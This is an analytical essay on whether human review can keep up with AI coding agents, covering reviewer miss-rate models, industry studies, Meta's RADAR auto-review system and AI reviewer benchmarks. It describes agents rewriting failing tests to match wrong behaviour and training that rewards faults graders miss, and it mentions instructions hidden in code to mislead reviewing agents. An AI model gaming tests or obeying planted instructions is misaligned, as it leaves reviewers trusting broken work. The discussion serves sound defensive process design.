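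With 40 items a week, the team can spend an hour on each. Eight items have faults, reviewers miss 22% of them, and about 1.8 faults get through. If agents double the output to 80 items, 16 have faults and each item gets only half an hour. Reviewers then miss 47% of the faults, so about 7.6 get through. That is roughly four times as many, because there are twice as many faults and reviewers are about twice as likely to miss each one.

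| How the team handles 80 items a week | Review hours | Faults let through |
|---|---|---|
| Read 40 for an hour, leave 40 in the queue | 40 | 1.8 |
| Add reviewers and read all 80 for an hour | 80 | 3.6 |
| Read all 80 for half an hour | 40 | 7.6 |
| Read 40 for an hour, merge 40 unread | 40 | 9.8 |

If the team lets the queue grow, 400 items will be waiting after ten weeks, which is another ten weeks of review. If the team doubles its review hours instead, reviewers will still miss 22% of faults, but twice as many faults will get through. To hold missed faults at 1.8 a week, the team would need 117 review hours a week, almost three times as many as before. Better agents would also help, but with half an hour of review per item, the share of faulty items would have to fall from 20% to below 5% to meet the same target.

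Reading everything quickly works better here than reading half of it carefully, because the first minutes of reading find the most faults. But if reviewers can tell in advance which items are risky, reading only those carefully can let through fewer faults. If 40 risky items contain 15 of the 16 faults, reading only those for an hour each lets through 4.3 faults, compared with 7.6 when everything is read quickly. Reading only the riskier half is better if it contains more than about two thirds of the faults.

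In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) recommends sorting work by risk. A configuration change would get an automatic check and a glance. A change to a payment system would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by a person who owns that system.

The factor of four depends on how carefully the team was already reading. If output doubles again to 160 items, escaped defects roughly triple, to 22 a week, because reviewers were already missing almost half the defects.

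### What overloaded teams do

People at the company that He and colleagues studied read less of the code and relied more on AI reviewers. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Because the total number of requests also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI tools reviewed 84% of requests by the end, up from 19%.

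He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-made pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers had no data on incidents, and counting undone changes leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

An approval without comments can follow a careful reading, and an approval under a person's name may come from an agent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech start-up where agents were involved in the approvals given from engineers' accounts. After the approval rule covered every account, these accounts gave 259 approvals. The median was 6.5 per account on days when the account approved anything. One engineer reported rechecking the agents' findings before approving.

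In October, this engineer approved two agent-built requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the requests went through without the fix. Reviewers did ask for changes on 5.2% of requests, up from 2.7% before the rule covered everyone, so they weren't approving everything automatically.

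A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, suggests that many reviewers only partly understand the agents' code they read (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

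In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, 45% of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, so teams may not be able to sort work reliably by risk. CodeRabbit benefits if companies think their reviewers can't cope. Respondents also had to judge how people across their organizations review, which they may not know very well.

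### The Faros report

The most alarming figures come from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, used two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 of its customers' teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the fewest people used AI tools with the two when the most did.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
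|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

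Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests by themselves, so nearly all of these changes happened while people were still starting and submitting the work.

The 31.3% is the increase in merges that neither people nor AI reviewed, not the share of merges that went unreviewed. Faros AI doesn't give the starting share. If it was 10%, it would now be about 13%, and if it was 40%, about 53%. If the 31.3% refers to the number of such merges per developer, the share rose less, because developers also merged 16.2% more requests overall. A starting share of 10% would then have become 11.3%.

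In *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, Faros AI concludes from this figure that review gates are open "in a meaningful share of cases", but the increase alone doesn't show that. Osmani makes a similar mistake with bugs, writing that the defect rate per developer rose "from 9% to 54%". Those percentages are two separate increases in bugs per developer, 9% in Faros AI's 2025 report and 54% in this one.

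The incident figures don't fit together well. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged requests by 16.2%, incidents per request should have risen by about 36%, far less than the reported 242.7%. The same calculation for bugs gives 33%, close to the 28.7% that Faros AI reports.

Averaging percentage changes across teams could explain the gap. Suppose two teams each merge 100 requests a quarter. One team's incidents rise from one to six, or 500%, while the other's fall from 20 to 18, or 10%. The average change per team is +245%, although total incidents rise only from 21 to 24. The two measures may also come from different groups of teams. The claim that each merged request is more than three times as likely to cause an incident needs better support.

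The rise in review time also doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers put in more effort. A 441.5% increase would raise a median of four hours to almost 22, but a request can spend most of that time waiting for its author or reviewer. Comments per request rose by only 25%, and Faros AI notes that AI reviewers wrote some of them.

### Why Chen and Stratton found no rise in bugs

Chen and Stratton also found that review slowed after firms adopted agents, but found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Their sample and Faros AI's both consist of firms that pay for engineering analytics, so any unusual discipline among such firms may not explain why the results differ.

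The results may also differ because the two studies counted different things. Chen and Stratton had no data on incidents, which are failures in a running system, such as outages. They could therefore have missed an increase in outages caused by agents. But the results also differ for bugs, which both studies counted.

How heavily teams used AI may explain part of this disagreement. Faros AI compared teams at their own lowest and highest levels of AI use, while Chen and Stratton measured the average effect across a firm that had adopted agents. If bugs rose only in teams that used AI very heavily, the firm's average might hardly change.

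Differences in method probably matter more. Faros AI compared each team with itself at another time, and most teams presumably used AI most heavily late in the two years. Suppose bug reports rose by 40% everywhere because products had become more complicated. Faros AI's method would associate the whole increase with AI, while Chen and Stratton would subtract it because they compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI.

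Faros AI also reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so a measure of quality that stayed the same would not appear. Its results also vary a lot between samples. In the 2025 report, merged requests per developer rose by 98% and their size by 154%, compared with 16.2% and 51.3% in the 2026 report. Faros AI warns against treating the two reports as a trend.

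Chen and Stratton's result is therefore better evidence of what happens to bugs at a typical firm, and it counts against the claim that most firms respond to overload by rubber-stamping. It doesn't rule out rubber-stamping in some teams, or a rise in rare and serious failures. The growth in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company shows that a firm can review less closely without a clear change in its usual quality measures.

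### Are open-source reviewers becoming less careful?

In open-source projects, findings about the quality of oversight depend on what researchers count as review. Yu and colleagues found that people became more lenient as they reviewed more of agents' work. The share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), however, found that human review of agent-made pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-made pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written requests.

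Both findings can be right, because one is about how people review and the other is about whether anyone reviews at all. A project could start reviewing every request made by an agent while each reviewer reads less carefully.

For 40.1% of agent-made requests, the only person who reviewed the work was the developer who had called on the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems fairer when they wrote the instructions and may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task, although a developer who reads the agent's code closely is still checking something they did not write.

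Even a human comment may not be an assessment of the code. In projects with both agent-made and human-written requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found human reviews on about 30% of the former and 31% of the latter. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent-made requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written requests.

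### When wrong work looks right

In the reading-time model, every fault is equally easy to find, so each extra half hour of reading roughly halves the share missed. Some faults in agents' work may be harder to find than others. Companies commonly train models by having a grader, which can be a person, another model or a set of tests, score many attempts and then reinforcing those that scored well. If the grader accepts a wrong answer as correct, training reinforces it too. Over time, the model makes fewer of the mistakes the grader can detect, while those the grader can't detect remain or become more common.

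A reviewer who relies on the same signs as the grader will miss the same faults. If these faults take ten times as long to find as ordinary ones, a reviewer who reads for an hour will miss 86% of them, compared with 22% of ordinary faults. Running the code on new inputs, or recalculating a result from the original data, may work much better than another hour of reading.

Osmani warns that when an agent's change to a program makes a test fail, the agent may rewrite the test to expect the new, wrong behavior. All the tests then pass, and the rewritten test makes the error look like correct behavior. Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to tests before they read the code.

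Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* that using agents instead of chatbots removed almost all "loud" failures, in which a script doesn't run or doesn't return every result. It removed only about half of the "silent" failures, in which a script finishes normally but gives a wrong number, so most of the remaining failures were silent. The study doesn't show that training caused this pattern. Agents can run a script and see error messages, which would be enough to produce it.

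A falling rejection rate is weak evidence that quality has improved. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. They reject 160 changes and let 40 faulty ones through. A new model makes only 100 faulty changes in 1,000, but 50 of them look right. Reviewers catch 10% of those 50 and still catch 80% of the rest. Rejections fall from 160 to 45, but the number of faulty changes that get through rises from 40 to 55.

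The rejection rate has fallen from 16% to 4.5% and the model makes half as many mistakes, but more of them reach users. If all the remaining faults had been as easy to find as before, a 4.5% rejection rate would have meant only about 11 escaped defects. A manager who sees only the rejection rate can't tell these two cases apart, and may decide that agents' work now needs less review.

Grading doesn't have to lead to this. A grader using thorough tests that the model couldn't see or alter would catch many faults that a human reader would miss, and training would make those faults rarer too. How much a company can infer from a low rejection rate therefore depends on how the agent was trained, which the company usually doesn't know in detail.

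### Measuring what reviewers miss

Most of the easily available numbers measure the review process, not its quality. Woodruff points out that approval times fall both when changes become easier to understand and when a company loosens its rules for approval. A dashboard would show the same improvement in both cases.

A company can directly measure what share of faults its reviewers miss by planting some itself. In the example with 45 rejections, reviewers catch 45% of all faults, so they should catch about 45% of planted faults of the same kinds. Dividing the 45 rejections by 0.45 gives an estimate of 100 faulty changes, so about 55 got through.

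The accuracy of the estimate depends on which faults the company plants. If it plants only ordinary ones, reviewers will catch 80% of them, and the company will conclude that only 11 real faults got through. The company would do better to plant copies of faults that reviewers missed in the past, including those that caused incidents.

Companies can test their tests in a similar way. In mutation testing, which Osmani recommends, software makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as changing a "greater than" sign to "less than", and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the tests would probably miss a similar mistake by an agent. Test coverage, which reviewers often look at, only shows which lines of code ran during the tests.

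A company can audit approved work without guessing what the faults will look like. It picks changes at random and has someone check them much more thoroughly than usual. In the example, reviewers approved 955 changes, of which 55 were faulty. A thorough audit of 100 should find about six faults, compared with about one if reviewers had approved only 11 faulty changes. At three hours per change, this would take 300 hours, or about six hours a week for a year. The auditor needs to use methods the first reviewer didn't, or the audit will miss the same faults.

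As a cheaper method, Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking some of the work when a reviewer has approved many requests in a row. A short streak is weak evidence of poor review. At the fintech start-up, where reviewers asked for changes on 5.2% of requests, about a third of runs of 20 requests would pass without an objection by chance. Even a long streak is only a reason to recheck the work, since good work also produces long streaks.

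Companies should also count the faults that reach users and trace them to the changes that caused them. Faros AI recommends comparing incidents, including minor ones, with the number of requests and the number of lines changed. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each of its engineers introduces. It lets most low-risk changes through without human review, but if an engineer ships risky changes without asking for review, a human reviews their work until their record improves.

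Counts of escaped defects arrive late, and some defects are never found, but these counts measure harm more directly than approval rates do. Few companies seem to collect them. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organizations tracked escaped defects, while 30% said they tracked token use.

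## How much of the checking can machines take over?

Machines can take over nearly all the checks that people can define in advance, but a smaller share of the work of reading what agents produce. They already do a lot of both. Osmani cites GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by its Copilot tool, a tenfold increase in under a year, and reports that more than one in five reviews on the platform involve an agent. Whether this saves people time depends on how many faults the machines find and how much work their false alarms create.

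### Tests and other fixed rules

Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of $100 or more, and an agent writes code that gives it only on orders above $100. If the agent then tests orders of $50 and $150, both tests pass. If it bases a third test, for an order of exactly $100, on its own code, the test will check that the customer is charged for delivery, and it will pass too. If someone based that test on the shop's rule instead, it would check that delivery is free, and it would fail.

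AI reviewers need an outside standard. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no specification can only check the code against itself.

A company can hand over more of the checking to machines if a person first decides what the right results are. Automatic checks work well for formatting, known security weaknesses, rules about which parts of a program may call which others, and mathematical proofs in Lean. A person has to write a rule only once, but reviewers have to read every change. If a rule takes an hour to write and saves two minutes of review per change, it makes up for that hour after 30 changes.

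Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to specify, such as the poor code quality that led METR's maintainers to reject patches that had passed. A person or a machine has to read the code to catch these problems.

### What an AI review costs

Anthropic sells a service in which several agents read a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault. A further step then tries to filter out false alarms. A review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. Customers can have the service review every new version of a pull request, so at $20 per review, a request with five versions would cost $100. The median user in Jellyfish's data spent $81 on tokens in May 2026, which would pay for about four reviews.

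The state of the code also affects the price. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* tested four review agents, and a fifth that fixed what they found, on 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 repositories, using each of three language models. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that goes down when code contains, for example, duplicated logic or deeply nested conditions. Among pull requests of the same size, the agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point. The median score was 2.8 in the unhealthy group and 9.7 in the healthy group, a difference that corresponds to 22% to 35% fewer tokens for the healthy group.

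The agents took more steps to review unhealthy code but did not write more comments about it. When the researchers adjusted for file length, the link with CodeHealth disappeared, so agents probably spend more on unhealthy code because the files are longer. Splitting up long files may therefore save tokens, but raising the CodeHealth score in other ways may not. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before the analysis but after the review agents had started running. One researcher works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric.

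### Faults found and false alarms

The two best AI reviewers in one recent benchmark each found about 33% of known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had introduced defects into open-source projects, which the projects later fixed. The two best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own first reviews, found 46% and 49% of the most severe defects.

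Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although the models that judged the reviews rated 78% of its comments useful. Developers who judge a reviewer by how sensible its comments seem could therefore trust it far too much.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged. They may be right, but their result doesn't show that people would do better. Every defect in the benchmark had got into a project, so anyone who reviewed the code change missed it. The benchmark also leaves out defects that reviewers caught before the merge, and ones that a model judged impossible to spot from the code change. The models tested are about a year old, so newer ones may find more.

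Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the code review service's findings as incorrect, and that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. But the first figure excludes any wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking, and neither figure measures how many faults the service missed.

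In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured both misses and false alarms. They compared a review tool from Alibaba, where several of them work, with the review commands built into Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The test used 200 pull requests for which experts had verified 1,505 review comments.

To see what the results could mean for a reviewer's time, we can use the earlier model in which a person takes 40 minutes on average to find a fault. The time a person needs to find a share *s* of the faults is:

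reading time = −40 × ln(1 − *s*) minutes

A person takes about 16 minutes to find a third of them, so an AI reviewer that finds a third saves that much reading, minus the time people spend dismissing its false alarms. The last column of the table assumes one minute for each AI comment that matched none of the experts'.

| Reviewer | Known issues found | Unmatched comments per request | Tokens per review | Human time saved per request |
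|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's tool (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20.0% | 2.9 | 0.4 million | 6 minutes |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 28.9% | 27.7 | 5.7 million | −14 minutes |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.8) | 12.7% | 5.0 | 2.1 million | under 1 minute |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 4.9% | 1.0 | 0.5 million | 1 minute |

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found the most issues but would have slowed reviewers down. It wrote 37 more unmatched comments than Alibaba's tool for each additional issue it found. The table may understate the tools' value, since experts can overlook issues too and some unmatched comments were probably correct. It may also overstate their value, because dismissing a plausible but wrong comment can take much longer than a minute.

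Alibaba's tool gives each file to a separate agent with fixed instructions and limits how much other code the agent can look up. Finally, a model deletes comments that the code change contradicts. This model doesn't see the other code the agent looked up, so it is less likely to repeat the agent's reasoning.

An AI review can also make people less careful. Gergely often hears from developers that their colleagues approve a request if the AI reviewer has no real comments. In the reading-time model, someone who reads for an hour misses 22% of the faults. If an AI reviewer first removes a third of the faults and the person then reads for only half an hour, 31% of the original faults get through. The person would have to read for about 44 minutes to keep that share at 22%.

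### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer's benchmark score can overstate how much it will catch in the work of a similar model. Suppose the reviewer normally catches 60% of faults, and an agent's code contains 100. Of these, 70 are of a kind both models tend to overlook, such as failing to handle two users saving the same file at once. If the reviewer catches 10% of those 70 and 60% of the other 30, it finds 25 faults instead of 60.

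Adding a second AI reviewer may not help much, for the same reason. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each reviewer misses 40% of faults (*m* = 40%), one reviewer lets 40 of 100 through. Adding a second reduces this to 16 if their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), or to 28 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. If both always miss the same faults (*ρ* = 1), the second review costs money but catches nothing more.

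Two reviews by the same model overlap a good deal, but not completely. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of models taking multiple-choice tests. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guesses among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had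 more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

A company with only one model should at least start a new session for a second review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that a review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly lower than the fresh session's score.

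AI reviewers that rewrite code can also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 competition problems and corrected each other's solutions without running them. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed the tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. But GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's solutions from 91.4% to 82.8%, fixing three solutions and breaking 13.

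Claude working alone did about as well as GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, and cost $0.23 per problem rather than $0.44. A company that can use the stronger model to write the code may gain little by using it as a reviewer instead. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the average score did not change significantly.

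### How Meta merges changes that nobody has read

Meta has automated review on a large scale, but only for changes it considers low-risk. Its system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (a diff is a pull request). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the backlog that led to it. Over a year, significant lines per diff rose by 105.9% and diffs per developer by 51%, so lines per developer roughly tripled. AI agents were responsible for more than 80% of the increase in diffs per developer. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

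Suppose one of Meta's agents submits a diff that removes unused code. RADAR first checks whether the diff is eligible. The agent works from a runbook, a set of instructions for one type of change. The runbook qualifies only if its diffs have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted (undone) them. Meta also limits how many diffs from each runbook RADAR may merge per day. Changes to open-source code, or to code subject to financial reporting rules, always go to a person.

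Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the diff is to cause an incident and ranks it against other diffs. A diff from a runbook with a good record can continue if it ranks among the safest 50%. The usual limit is 20% for other AI-made diffs and 5% for human-written ones, although each part of Meta can set its own limits.

A language model then reads the code and must classify every change in the diff as a safe type, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security weakness, the diff goes to a human reviewer.

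The diff must also pass deterministic checks, such as automatic builds and tests, which give the same result every time because they don't depend on a model's judgment. If it passes everything, RADAR waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it, then merges it. Meta calls merging "landing".

If RADAR verifies a diff written by a person, the author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterward. If the diff meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review.

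When a fixed program makes the same mechanical change in thousands of places, people at Meta can approve the program once, and RADAR then accepts its diffs without an AI review or a risk score. This saves the most human time per change because one review covers thousands of changes.

### Low-risk changes and low incident rates

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. The diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

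These ratios do not show that machine review is as good as human review, because Meta selected the diffs for being low-risk. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs cause 40% of the incidents, so before any review, a flagged diff is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favors edits such as formatting, which would rarely cause an incident even without review.

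The rates also include the 38% of RADAR-reviewed diffs that RADAR did not land. If none of those landed in some other way, nobody could have reverted them, and the revert rate among the diffs RADAR landed would be just over half that of other diffs, instead of a third.

Stronger evidence comes from a footnote, according to which experts at Meta examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a reviewer would have missed the faults too, but such judgments are hard to make in hindsight. Meta could test this directly by sending a random half of the eligible diffs to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes of the two halves.

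Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not get worse, but they report the same two ratios only for all 535,000 diffs combined, not separately for before and after the change. Other companies therefore can't use the data to judge how far they can safely relax such a limit.

The paper says RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but no time can fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets this as 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the cut about 77%. The paper doesn't give the two medians in hours, which are needed to tell which reading is right. It also reports that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Both comparisons probably overstate RADAR's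 effect, since people would presumably also have handled its simple diffs faster than average.

### When a person should read a change

A person should read a change when the expected loss that reading prevents is greater than the cost of reading. Let *d* be the probability that the change still contains a fault after the machine checks, *s* the share of such faults that the reader would find, *L* the loss avoided by catching one, and *r* the cost of the reader's time. Without reading, the expected loss from faults is *d* × *L*. Reading removes a share *s* of it, so it is worthwhile if:

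*d* × *s* × *L* > *r*

Suppose half an hour of reading costs $50 and, as in the reading-time model, finds 53% of the faults.

| Change | Chance of a fault | Loss from a missed fault | Loss that reading prevents | Read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | 10% | $100 | $5 | No |
| Internal dashboard | 20% | $400 | $42 | No |
| Payment calculation | 1% | $50,000 | $264 | Yes |

The payment change is the only one worth reading, even though it is the least likely to contain a fault. A company that sorted changes only by the chance of a fault would have its reviewer read the dashboard change instead.

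If an AI reviewer first removes a third of the faults, the loss that reading prevents also falls by a third. For the payment change it falls to $176, and someone should still read it. If reading a change used to prevent a $60 loss, it now prevents a $40 loss, and the change is better left unread. AI review therefore saves the most human time on changes that were only just worth reading. The saving is larger if the remaining faults are also hard for people to find, because *s* falls too. But a low *s* may only mean that the change needs a check other than reading.

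When reviewers have more work than time, wages understate the cost of reading. If a reviewer could spend the next half hour preventing either a $60 loss or a $200 loss, the change with the $60 risk has to wait, even though reviewing it would save more than the reviewer is paid for that time. Reviewers should start with the changes where review prevents the most loss per hour.

The team that builds Claude Code thinks about review similarly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), three of its members write that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise way to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Claude reviews and corrects most of the team's changes at least once before a person sees them.

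### Auditing what nobody read

The rule depends on *d*, and a company can't learn *d* for unread changes just by waiting for complaints. It can estimate *d* with random audits like those that show what reviewers miss. Auditing only the suspicious changes would make *d* look too high.

Suppose a company leaves 10,000 changes a year unread, and each missed fault costs $2,000. At $50 for a half-hour review, reading every change would be worthwhile if more than 4.7% were faulty. To estimate the fault rate, the company has someone spend an hour reading each of 100 randomly chosen changes, which finds 78% of the faults in them. The sample costs $10,000, while a half-hour review of every change would cost $500,000.

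If the auditors find nothing, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3.8%, and it can keep leaving these changes unread. If they find two faults, the best estimate is 2.6%, but the true rate could be as high as 8%, so the company should audit more changes before deciding.

Each type of change needs its own audit, since an average over all 10,000 changes could hide a bad runbook that makes 200 of them. Even then, audits are unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one of the 10,000 changes would take down the whole service, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. Fixed rules should therefore keep such changes out of the unread group, as RADAR's exclusions are meant to do.

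### Should people stop reviewing code?

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, wants to go much further than Meta. In *The End of Code Review*, he argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, at lower cost. He thinks having people review agents' code creates a bottleneck without providing real assurance, because reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests. He would have people decide only on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person has to be legally accountable.

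Monperrus's point about scale is strong, but the evidence that agents are good enough is weaker. Much of it comes from benchmarks in which agents solve programming tasks, which is different from noticing a fault in someone else's solution. He also calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and Li and colleagues consider variation between runs one of the two main weaknesses of current review agents. People also don't always rubber-stamp agents' code. Reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied wrote more comments and sent more changes back after agents arrived.

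Monperrus recognizes that a reviewing agent can miss faults, and suggests requiring several agents to agree before a merge. This helps less than it might because agents tend to make the same mistakes, and requiring agreement also causes more false alarms. If each of three agents wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, independently of the others, they will hold up 27% of sound changes. He also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that nobody has a complete defense against this. Until someone does, projects that accept code from strangers have a good reason to keep a person in the process.

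Houck objects that review was never mainly about finding defects. In a Microsoft study he cites, only 14% of review comments were about defects. Through review, junior engineers learn how experienced ones think, and a team comes to understand its own system. If machines take over review, he expects the loss to show up months later, when something breaks and nobody remembers why the code works as it does. Willison quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who says that having to explain a change to others is slow, but is partly how people discover whether they still agree about the system.

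Monperrus thinks agents can write better explanations than a busy colleague would. But people have to read an explanation to learn from it, which takes some of the time automation was supposed to save. In *Party of one for code review*, Beck points out that the traditional arguments for review assume several people working slowly enough to read each other's code. That assumption may no longer hold where agents write most of the code, however valuable the learning is.

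Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, shares Houck's worry but thinks review is the wrong remedy. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), she asks why teams wait until the code is finished to discuss it. She proposes that engineers design and program together, turn the important design rules into automatic tests, and review finished code only in exceptional cases, such as when a change crosses a security boundary or the team feels unsure about it.

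The routing rule can account for this disagreement by adding *k*, the value of what people learn by reading a change. They should then read a change when *d* × *s* × *L* + *k* > *r*. In the example, the dashboard change would be worth reading if *k* were more than $8, and the help page change if *k* were more than about $45. Houck believes *k* is large. Laycock argues that a team can learn the same things elsewhere for less money. Having four engineers design a project together for an hour costs $400 at the same wage, while half-hour reviews of the project's 40 changes would cost $2,000.

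Nobody seems to have measured *k*, but Laycock's approach looks better for routine changes, from which reviewers learn little. The company still has to check whether the agent followed the design. *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, by Aviator, which sells developer tools, proposes that people review plans and acceptance criteria instead of long code changes. Some readers objected that this only moves the problem if the agent writes both the code and the tests. In the delivery example, a person who approved the rule "free delivery on orders of $100 or more" would still need to make sure a test covered an order of exactly $100.

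Smaller changes would help under any of these approaches. Houck considers much of the review burden self-inflicted, and cites a 2016 study of 911 Microsoft developers in which only 26% always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted for review. Agents can split up a large change and describe each part for the price of some tokens, though the author still has to check that the descriptions are true.

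Accountability is harder to transfer to machines. One developer told Houck and his colleagues that leaving the final review to AI wasn't an option because "my approval puts my name on it". Being accountable makes reviewers more careful only if they have time to read the change. When nobody reads a change, a company can hold someone responsible for the rule that let it through and for auditing whether the rule still works.

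## Will human checking limit the gains from AI?

Human checking will limit the gains from AI as long as each piece of work needs about as much human review as before. Amdahl's law gives a simple estimate of the limit. The computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed it in the 1960s to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than expected.

Suppose a piece of software takes 100 hours, 80 for writing and 20 for review. If agents make the writing ten times faster, it takes 8 hours and the review still takes 20. The total falls to 28 hours, so the whole job is about 3.6 times faster. If review is a share *r* of the work and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then:

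overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

Even if writing took no time, the 20 hours of review would remain, so the job could be at most five times faster. Making the writing another ten times faster would raise the speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8, while doubling the speed of review instead would raise it to 5.6.

The gains are more limited if agents speed up less of the work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that writing and testing code make up roughly 30% of software development. If agents did all of that instantly and nothing else changed, development would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

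Amdahl's law assumes that review time per unit of output stays fixed. If the agents' code took 50% longer to review, the speedup in the example would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. The calculation also assumes that people who no longer need to write code can review it instead, which is only partly true when reviewers need to know the code.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification will become the main limit on economic growth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify.

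The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Companies use an agent for a task once this cost drops below a person's wage. The cost to verify depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ the checker's experience

A compiler error shows up within milliseconds, but the outcome of an investment in a start-up may take years to learn. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. A company can afford to verify a task if the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for that check.

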